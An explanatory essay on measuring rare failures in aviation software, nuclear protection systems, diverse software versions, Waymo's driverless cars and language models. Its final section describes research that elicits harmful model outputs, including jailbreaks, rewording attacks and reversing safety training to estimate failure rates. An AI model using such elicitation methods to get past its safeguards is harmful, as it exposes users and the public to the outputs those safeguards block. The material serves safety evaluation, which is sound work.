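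### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Aviation authorities require that any catastrophic failure condition, such as one that prevents a safe landing, occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain the figure with a fleet of 100 aircraft, each of which flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. The fleet logs about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 conditions to guard against. At one in a billion hours, each condition has a 1% chance of occurring during the fleet's life. The limit applies to each condition and not to the whole aircraft, so the 100 conditions together could still cause about one accident. (Some people now propose the same limit for neural networks.)

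Confirming this limit at 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, according to the zero-failure bound. One machine running continuously would need about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years, and any change to the software would restart the count.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered whether faster testing could help. It can help when the system has little to do. If a program receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to run, testers can simulate years of use in minutes. But a flight control program handles ten or more inputs a second and already uses most of its computer's capacity, so a test takes about as long as the flight it simulates.

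### Debugging records, good practice and proof

Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to extrapolate how debugging improves a program's reliability. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six recorded repairs. If the trend continued, the program would meet a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights after 23 repairs. But the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

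Debugging slows down because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that after 40 failures of a command and control system, its total running time in testing was 22 times its estimated average time between failures. After 130 failures, the total was 70 times the estimated average. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

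In a Bayesian analysis, prior knowledge can make up for the missing tests only if it already supports nearly the same conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. An observer who concludes from the same test that it will probably run for a million hours must have more or less believed that beforehand.

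The most obvious source for that belief is the developer's record. If a development method has produced an adequate program in each of n projects, the same kind of calculation gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next program will be adequate too. After ten successes, that is 92%. A mathematical proof is stronger evidence, but it still depends on its specification and assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining all this evidence supports somewhat stronger claims, but still far short of one in a billion.

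### Certifying the development process

Aviation regulators accept this conclusion. The software standard DO-178B and its successor assign no failure probability to finished software, because methods for estimating one "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the level required. Developers must instead follow a set process of reviews, tests and documentation, which is stricter for software whose failure would have worse consequences. The limit of one failure in a billion hours therefore doesn't cover failures caused by software mistakes.

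Littlewood and Strigini object that this means requiring a very low failure rate and then certifying the software by a method that can't establish it. If the limit came from an analysis of acceptable risk to passengers, it ought to cover every cause of a crash. *Design for validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, as admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software it had certified for the Airbus A320, an early airliner that depended on software for flight control.

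The main argument for the process is that it seems to have worked. Littlewood and Rushby think experience in service has justified using such software where failures must be as rare as one in a billion hours. But this evidence came after passengers had flown on the software for years. It also supports trusting future programs only as far as they resemble past ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

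In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back on their earlier work and report that some people had cited it to defend the standard, arguing that nobody can demonstrate the probability anyway. They still want the probability stated, even if it shows that regulators have little reason for confidence before a system enters service. Deploying the system would then be an open decision to accept a risk. This seems the better policy, since the uncertainty exists whether or not it is stated on the certificate.

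### Sizewell B

British nuclear regulators instead required less of the software. The Sizewell B reactor in Suffolk has a computerised primary protection system that shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. Each occasion when it needs to act is called a "demand". According to Littlewood and Strigini, the plant's protection as a whole had to fail less than once in 10 million demands. The table shows how many simulated demands without a failure would support various limits on the probability of failure per demand at 99% confidence, and how long the tests would take if each took one minute.

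| Failure-rate limit, per demand | Tests without a failure | Time at one test a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 1 month |
| 1 in 10 million | 46 million | 88 years |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 8,800 years |

In 1991, draft guidance from the nuclear inspectorate ruled out assuming a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for any safety-critical software. The requirement for Sizewell B's primary system was only a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. The system has about 100,000 lines of code, so it was implausible to claim that the software was free of mistakes.

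A second protection system made this modest figure tolerable. It is simpler, uses fixed wiring instead of software, and can shut the reactor down by itself. If it failed once in 10,000 demands, independently of the first, both would fail together once in 10 million. But a minister told Parliament that the second system would protect only against the "less unlikely" faults (Hansard, 1989). For the rarest faults, the reactor depends on the software alone, and the rarity of the fault compensates for the lack of a backup. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 years would go unanswered once in 10 million years.

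The statistical tests were part of a wider programme. British regulators expect both evidence that the manufacturer followed good practice and independent checks of the finished product. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) report in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* that testers put the final version of the primary system through 5,000 simulated demands, enough to support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per demand at 99% confidence.

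The conditions for such a test are unusually easy to meet in a reactor. The system resets after each shutdown, so one test doesn't affect the next. Its response is also easy to check, because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown. The hardest condition to meet is that simulated emergencies occur in the same proportions as real ones, which requires estimating how often pumps, pipes and control rods fail.

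If a test of this kind reveals a failure, engineers correct the software and start again from zero. A program that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 0.7% chance of passing all 5,000 tests. If the corrections don't improve the program, each restart gives it another chance to pass, as resubmission does for a bad lot.

Faster computers have made millions of simulated tests more practical than in the 1990s. Littlewood and Strigini note that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the program that checks the answers is correct. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the checker would miss a serious fault, running ten times as many tests does not reduce that chance.

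The same problem returned with the UK EPR, a newer reactor design whose protection system had to fail less than once in a billion demands. During its review, the safety regulator HSE recorded that the designers had reduced the reliability they claimed for computer-based systems. The designers also added another protection system, the NCSS. ONR, HSE's successor, lists matters the designers had to resolve before construction, including evidence that the NCSS differs sufficiently from the computerised systems.

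A backup of this kind works because a reactor has a safe state that a simple device can reach. An aircraft in flight can't switch off its controls, so its backup must be able to fly it.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

If a developer can't show that one program is reliable enough, they might run several and take a majority vote. In "N-version programming", separate teams write these programs from the same specification. If three programs each failed on one input in a million, and their failures were independent, two or more would fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. The developer could support the first figure with tests and calculate the second from it.

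Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a program that had already undergone several million tests.

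The programs were individually reliable, with six never failing and an average failure rate of 7 in 10,000 tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if programs with the same failure rates failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one California program failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

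In their results, if three programs were chosen at random from the 27, at least two would be wrong on about 37 tests in a million, compared with 702 for a single program. Voting among the three would therefore reduce failures by a factor of about 19, compared with about 640 if the failures were independent.

Some of the shared failures came from the same misunderstanding. When three points lie on a straight line, the other two can be in the same direction from one of them or in opposite directions, and more than one student checked for only one of these cases. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Four students shared a different mistake, comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which loses precision, but this made programs fail together on only eight tests.

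Knight and Leveson's result came from short programs, 327 to 1,004 lines long, written by students. They defend its relevance by noting that the most experienced programmer's version also shared several faults with other versions, and that developers would probably duplicate only small, critical parts of a real system. They caution that the result might not extend to other applications. Later experiments also found dependent failures, and Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent them.

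Separate teams can fail together without copying each other because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ_A(x) be the chance that a program from team A fails on input x, and θ_B(x) the same for team B. Averaged over the inputs met in use,

chance that both fail = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where p_A and p_B are the programs' average failure rates. The covariance is positive if the teams tend to find the same inputs hard. It would be negative if inputs that were hard for one team were easy for the other, and the pair would then do better than independence predicts. So there is a case for making teams use different methods, but the formula doesn't say how different the methods must be.

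Testing can't justify multiplying the versions' failure rates either. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Anyone who took this as evidence of independence would calculate a failure rate of 3 in 10 billion hours, which is over 300 times too low. Testers would have to run the combined system for as long as a single program to rule out joint failures at the required rate.

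In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a British study group that advised the nuclear regulator called claims of extremely high reliability "not believable" when they were based on complete independence between software versions. The group still thought that using diverse software could be useful, and Airbus's record supports this. Littlewood and Rushby know of no critical failure in the company's flight control systems where it had used diverse software.

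### Language models that make the same mistakes

Cost used to limit N-version programming, because three versions take about three times as much work as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have begun generating many versions from one specification. Developers also use one model to check another's work, in the same hope that the two will make different mistakes.

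Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. This makes voting less reliable, because agreement between models is weaker evidence that their answer is right.

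The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't give the chance that a checker misses a particular error. If two models screen commands and each misses about 5% of the dangerous ones, an operator can test both on a few thousand dangerous commands to measure how often they miss the same one. Butler and Finelli describe a difficulty that arises when the claimed joint failure rate is too low to observe.

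### Giving a proof a probability

Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplying probabilities is legitimate. It grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B and concerns two protection systems, or channels, either of which can make the plant safe. Channel A is complex, and testers can measure its failure rate. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it would never fail in a critical way however long it ran. The evidence for perfection could include a formal proof.

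Let p_A be the chance that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the chance that B is imperfect. If B is perfect, the pair never fails. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does. The pair then fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

chance that both fail on a demand ≤ p_A · p_B

Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary programs doesn't give the probability that both fail, because a hard input makes both more likely to fail. But B's perfection is a property of the whole program and doesn't vary between inputs, so once p_A and p_B are known, learning that A has failed on a particular demand doesn't change the probability that B is perfect.

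If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the pair fails on average at most once in 100,000 demands. That average combines a 99% chance that the pair never fails with a 1% chance that it fails as often as once in 1,000 demands. A regulator who compares expected losses can use the average, but installing the same pair in 50 reactors wouldn't spread the risk, because B would be imperfect in all of them or in none.

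In practice, nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and one misunderstanding could undermine both channels. Littlewood and Rushby describe an incident in February 2005, when two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer produced the right commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Both the control and the warning failed because the designers had misunderstood when a fuel computer was healthy.

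Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that some shared mistake makes both channels useless:

chance of failure ≤ C + (1 − C) · P_A · P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates if there is no such mistake. With C at 1 in 100,000, P_A at 1 in 1,000 and P_B at 1 in 100, the result is about 2 in 100,000. Better channels then help very little. If P_A and P_B were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly above 1 in 100,000. British nuclear guidance recommends a limit of that size on claims about shared causes, so the method can't reach one in a billion either.

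Another version avoids C by keeping the assessors' confidence separate. If they are 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that p_B is, they can be at least 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands, because by the union bound the chance that either estimate is wrong is at most 15%. But the failure rate may be much higher in that 15%, so the 1-in-100-million figure can't be used directly in an expected-loss calculation.

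The value of p_B is the weakest part of the argument. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that estimates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible for carefully verified software, but acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such a probability. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often supposedly proved properties turned out to be false. Such records would provide evidence for estimating p_B. By the rule of three, supporting even the 1 in 100 estimate at 95% confidence would take about 300 comparable verified programs, all free of critical faults.

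## Driverless cars

The worst failures of driverless cars, like those of flight software, are too rare to measure before release. But a regulator can let a few cars onto public roads, see how they perform, and then decide whether to allow more. California has done this with Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with a far lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers. In November the state barred Waymo's cars from freeways.

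### The miles needed to measure deaths

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. If F is that rate per mile and C is the confidence level, the zero-failure bound gives the distance that the cars must cover without a death:

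n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F) = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have a 78% chance of failing the test because of at least one death. Testers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, also with 95% confidence, that a fleet is 20% less deadly than human drivers.

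Injuries are much easier to study, because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. Driverless cars would have to travel 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that their injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone before release. They recommend rules that change as evidence arrives, with pilot studies and scheduled safety reviews.

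### Permits in stages

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Waymo received the state's first permit for driverless testing in October 2018 (Automotive Fleet, *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, 2018). Three years later it received a deployment permit, which lets a company sell its service to the public. Robotaxis also need approval from the state's utilities commission (California DMV, 2021). In November 2025 the DMV widened the area where Waymo could operate, and the company began offering freeway trips to passengers in California.

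The DMV revised its rules in April 2026. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that most manufacturers must now drive 50,000 miles at each testing stage before moving to the next. They must also submit a description of their safety case (the argument and evidence that the car is safe enough) for the DMV to review.

The mileage requirement is far too low to show that a car is safe. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash supports an upper limit of 60 injury crashes per million miles, about 16 times the rate for human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates. The requirement does limit the harm from a bad design. A car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would have about two injury crashes in 50,000 miles.

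The same rule suggests how fast a fleet should grow. Suppose a company's cars have driven n miles without a death, so that the upper limit on their death rate is 3/n per mile. If the regulator allows another n miles, the upper limit on expected deaths over those miles is three, whatever n is. If it allows 10n miles, the limit is 30. This reasoning requires the new miles to resemble the old ones, so a company that moves from city streets to freeways has to build a new record.

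### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Waymo publishes the number of crashes per million miles in which anyone was injured, whoever was at fault:

| Area | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

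The benchmark matters as much as Waymo's own record. Waymo's cars do about equally well in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and most of the gap between 90% and 65% comes from the figures for human drivers.

Researchers built the benchmark from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo's cars use, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since crowded districts have more crashes. The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because both cars in a collision between two human drivers contribute miles to the total.

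Police never hear about many minor crashes, while Waymo must report all of its own. The researchers therefore raised the injury-crash rate for human drivers, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The comparison doesn't correct for some other differences, such as the time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it represents the average driver rather than a careful one.

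An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) notes that Austin was an exception.

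### What the record supports

The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected from the benchmark. Allowing for chance, the reduction is between about 79% and 85%, so a sceptic would have to find a large error in the benchmark. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures imply 3, compared with 58 expected. The range is wider because there were so few of these crashes, but the reduction is still at least 85% at 95% confidence.

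Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. At the 2013 national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. Even if none of Waymo's three most serious crashes was fatal, the upper limit on its death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the 1.09 for human drivers. If one of those crashes killed one person, the limit would be about 1.75.

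(The national rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo, since it includes freeways, country roads, lorries and motorcycles. It changes over time too, having fallen from 1.73 in 1994.)

Cars with 95% fewer serious crashes probably also cause fewer deaths, but this is an inference from one kind of crash to another. It would fail if driverless cars had a rare fault that was unusually deadly. Direct evidence may come soon. Quartz (2026) gives Waymo's total through March as over 220 million miles, which implies that Waymo drove about 4 million miles a week over the next three months. If the true death rate is 80% below the national one, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that it is lower. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027.

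### Simulating rare failures

A simulator can produce dangerous situations much more often than they occur on the road. Testers then scale down the failures to match real frequencies, a technique called importance sampling. If a situation x has probability O(x) on the road and Q(x) in the simulator, each failure in that situation counts as O(x)/Q(x) of a failure. Over N simulated trips,

failure rate ≈ (1/N) · Σ fail(xᵢ) · O(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

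Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van on one trip in 100,000, and the car hits the child one time in 1,000 when this happens. That is one collision in 100 million trips. Testers would need to simulate about 10 billion ordinary trips to see 100 collisions, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. If they put the child in half of the simulated trips, 200,000 trips would produce about 100 collisions. Each would count as only 1/50,000 of a collision, because the child appears 50,000 times as often as on ordinary trips. The estimate is therefore (100/50,000)/200,000, or 1 in 100 million.

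Oversampling reduces the testing needed by a factor of 50,000, but the estimate can look precise and still be badly wrong. Suppose the car also has a fault that causes a crash on one ordinary trip in a million. The simulation includes only about 100,000 ordinary trips, so there is a 90% chance that the fault never shows up. The testers would then report a rate of 1 in 100 million, apparently accurate to within 20%, when the true rate is about 100 times higher. Oversampling gives precise estimates for the dangers that testers thought of, but it tests everything else less thoroughly.

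The weights can also be wrong. If children run into the road ten times as often as the testers assumed, the true collision rate from that cause is ten times their estimate. Reweighting also cannot correct for simulated pedestrians who behave unlike real ones, or for situations the simulator never produces.

Waymo has used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about how the software handles human mistakes. But human crashes don't show the mistakes that only a driverless car would make, and those turned out to matter on freeways.

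### When the software changes

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), MIT researcher Bryan Reimer objects that the technology may have changed since the cars drove many of those miles. Waymo replies that its fleet has grown so quickly that recent driving makes up most of the total, and that splitting the record by version would leave too little data for each.

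Under a strict reading of the statistics, the count of miles driven would have to restart after every update, but then no version would ever have much of a record. Keeping the whole count assumes that no update makes the car worse. A compromise is to treat the old record as a prediction and check how quickly new driving could prove it wrong.

Counting injury crashes can quickly show whether a new version is much worse. In a week of about 4 million miles, a version that crashed as often as the human benchmark would have about 15 injury crashes, compared with 3 at Waymo's usual rate. Smaller changes take longer to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a crash rate has doubled, at 95% confidence, the fleet must drive enough miles to expect about nine crashes at the old rate. That takes three or four weeks for injury crashes, and about 800 million miles, or four years, for crashes with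 a serious injury or death.

Developers will not wait four years between updates, so they have to decide whether to release a new version mainly from tests done beforehand. Waymo checks each version against its own acceptance criteria, which cover the vehicle, its driving behaviour and its operation. These checks are part of the safety case, so a regulator who relies on it is mostly certifying Waymo's process for approving software, as aviation authorities do for aircraft software. The driving record then shows whether that process has worked so far.

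### The freeway ban

Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis over the problem (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Freeway rides began to return in late July.

The corrections did not prevent further incidents. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a notice from the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, that lists at least eight more between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. A few days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed.

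The DMV issued an order on 11 November, calling Waymo's driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another that had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. The DMV dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, so those three cars may not be the ones in the federal notice. The order covers only California, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. Its cars still carry passengers on city streets.

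Waymo then filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. At the end of November, one of the two problems still had no fix.

### One kind of failure or the overall rate

The best argument for judging Waymo by its overall rate is that people have to travel somehow. Waymo's figures imply that if regulators had taken all its cars off city streets and people had driven the same miles themselves, there would have been about 12 more injury crashes a week. Human drivers also go through cones and hit construction workers, and no state closes its freeways to them as a result. New technology will keep failing in unfamiliar ways that make the news, and a regulator that bans it after each such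 failure could easily cause more injuries than the bans prevent.

But the 82% reduction covers only city streets. Waymo excludes freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them, so the figure is not evidence about the freeway service that the DMV stopped. A freeway ban may still lead to more deaths if Waymo's cars are safer there than human drivers, but nobody has published the figures needed to tell.

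The lack of injuries is also weak evidence of safety. Waymo reports no injuries or collisions in the recent incidents. If that is true of all 11 cars in the federal notice, the chance of injury per incident could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. Waiting for injuries would be a slow way to estimate that chance, and the people at risk are construction workers, who gain little from safer taxi rides elsewhere.

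Repetition matters more than the number of incidents. Every car runs similar software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next is likely to do the same, as happened when three cars entered the same closure. The failures also continued after Waymo had paused the service, issued a recall and changed the software. This is evidence that the process for approving Waymo's updates is unreliable, at least for construction zones, even if the average crash rate is low.

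The DMV's decision therefore seems right, mainly because it removed only the part of the operating domain where the failures occurred and left alone the part with a good record. It also took effect just six days after the Burlingame incident, whereas withdrawing a provisionally approved drug can take years.

The conditions for ending the ban are vaguer. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. Another software update wouldn't be enough, given what happened after the last one. Better evidence would be the share of closures the cars handle correctly. Eleven incursions could mean the cars fail at one closure in 20 or one in 20,000, depending on how many they passed safely. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without an incursion. It could record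 some of these with little risk to workers, because it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. By early December 2026 there was no report that the DMV had lifted the ban.

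## Forecasting rare failures of language models

People send language models billions of queries a day, so a failure that happens once in a billion queries could occur within a day of release, whereas a fleet of driverless cars takes years to cover a billion miles. Developers can test a new model on only a tiny fraction of a day's queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that complies with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion prompts after release would include about a hundred.

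A test without failures gives little reassurance about a system that will be used a billion times. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation of an OpenAI model that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the misgrading rate is about 1 in 930, which would allow about a million failures in a billion uses.

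In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from a small test by measuring how likely each query is to cause a failure, even if it didn't cause one, and extrapolating from the riskiest queries.

### Fitting a line to the riskiest queries

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but with 74% at least once when it answered each one 10,000 times.

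Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the bad output its elicitation probability, p. Their forecast has five steps:

1. Estimate p for each test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, about 1 query in 1,000 reaches the highest score, about 2 in 1,000 reach the second highest, and so on.
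4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: ln(share of queries that score higher) = a · score + b.
5. For a deployment of n queries, find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n, and convert it back into a probability.

The result is a forecast of p for the worst query in the deployment. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one in a million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing the bad output, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

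| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query produces the bad output |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

Extrapolating along the line magnifies small errors in the measurements. If the worst query in 1,000 had a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 1 in 160 instead of 1 in 60.

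The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values tends to follow one of three types of distribution. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues chose this distribution partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, so it may not be the right one.

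### How far off the forecasts were

In the main test, which concerned misuse, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Jones and colleagues measured the chance that each query would make a Claude model produce one particular harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest chance among another 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecast used only the ten highest chances in the smaller set, so for comparison they also fitted a log-normal distribution to the whole set.

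The straight-line forecasts had a mean absolute error of 1.67 in base-10 logarithms, so they were typically wrong by a factor of about 47. The log-normal fit had an error of 2.37, a factor of about 235. If the worst query had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the sentence, a typical straight-line forecast would be either about 1 in 210 or about 1 in 470,000.

The same line can also be used to forecast other quantities:

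| Quantity forecast | Typical error, straight line | Typical error, log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the bad output from the worst query | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of queries whose chance is above a set level | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one bad output in the deployment | 19-fold | 330-fold |

For the worst query, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the 47-fold average, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 2,500 or more on average. A developer can't tell beforehand whether a forecast is one of these. The typical error fell from about 105-fold with 100 test queries to 22-fold with 1,000. The line tended to err on the safe side, underestimating the risk 34% of the time, while the log-normal fit underestimated it 72% of the time.

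Errors of this size make the forecast too imprecise for deciding whether a model meets a strict limit. If a developer will release a model only when the worst query's chance of causing a failure is below 1 in 1,000, a forecast of 1 in 10,000 is only ten times below the limit. The forecast is more useful as a warning that a model with no failures in testing will have some at a larger scale.

A harmful answer can take many forms, so the probability of one particular sentence is only a proxy for the probability of a harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each query and checked them for a key ingredient or technique. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. But these deployments had at most 10,000 queries, and assuming that none would be worse than the worst query in the test was typically off by only a factor of 3.

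When harmful answers are rare, finding them by sampling full answers takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduce this with importance sampling, which driverless-car developers also use to simulate rare accidents. They alter the model's internal activity so that it complies more often, then reweight the harmful answers to estimate how often the original model would give them. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Reichherzer and colleagues instead reverse the effect of the model's safety training. With about 1,000 graded answers, they could estimate failure rates as low as 1 in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. They also found that when failures took several forms, the altered model didn't always produce all of them, and weighting could then give badly wrong estimates.

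### Queries that the test leaves out

These methods make p easier to measure for a given query, but the forecast also depends on which queries are in the test. Suppose one user in 100,000 knows a jailbreak (a prompt that bypasses a model's safety training) that always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing it. The line in the example above would still give a probability of 1 in 15 for the worst of a million queries, even though about ten of them would be certain to succeed.

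Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast also fails on real prompts. They took chatbot users' prompts that the dataset marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest chance was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the highest chance among another 2,050 prompts was about 60 times the forecast made from 250. So forecasts may not err on the safe side for real users, as they tended to in the misuse test.

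Their remedy is to train the model to make its risk easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a small model had to keep a password secret. A gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts.

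This kind of training needs a safeguard, because a model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. Without one, the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block changes that would raise the risk scores, and recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training.

The chance that a model gives a harmful answer can depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the rewording most likely to produce one.

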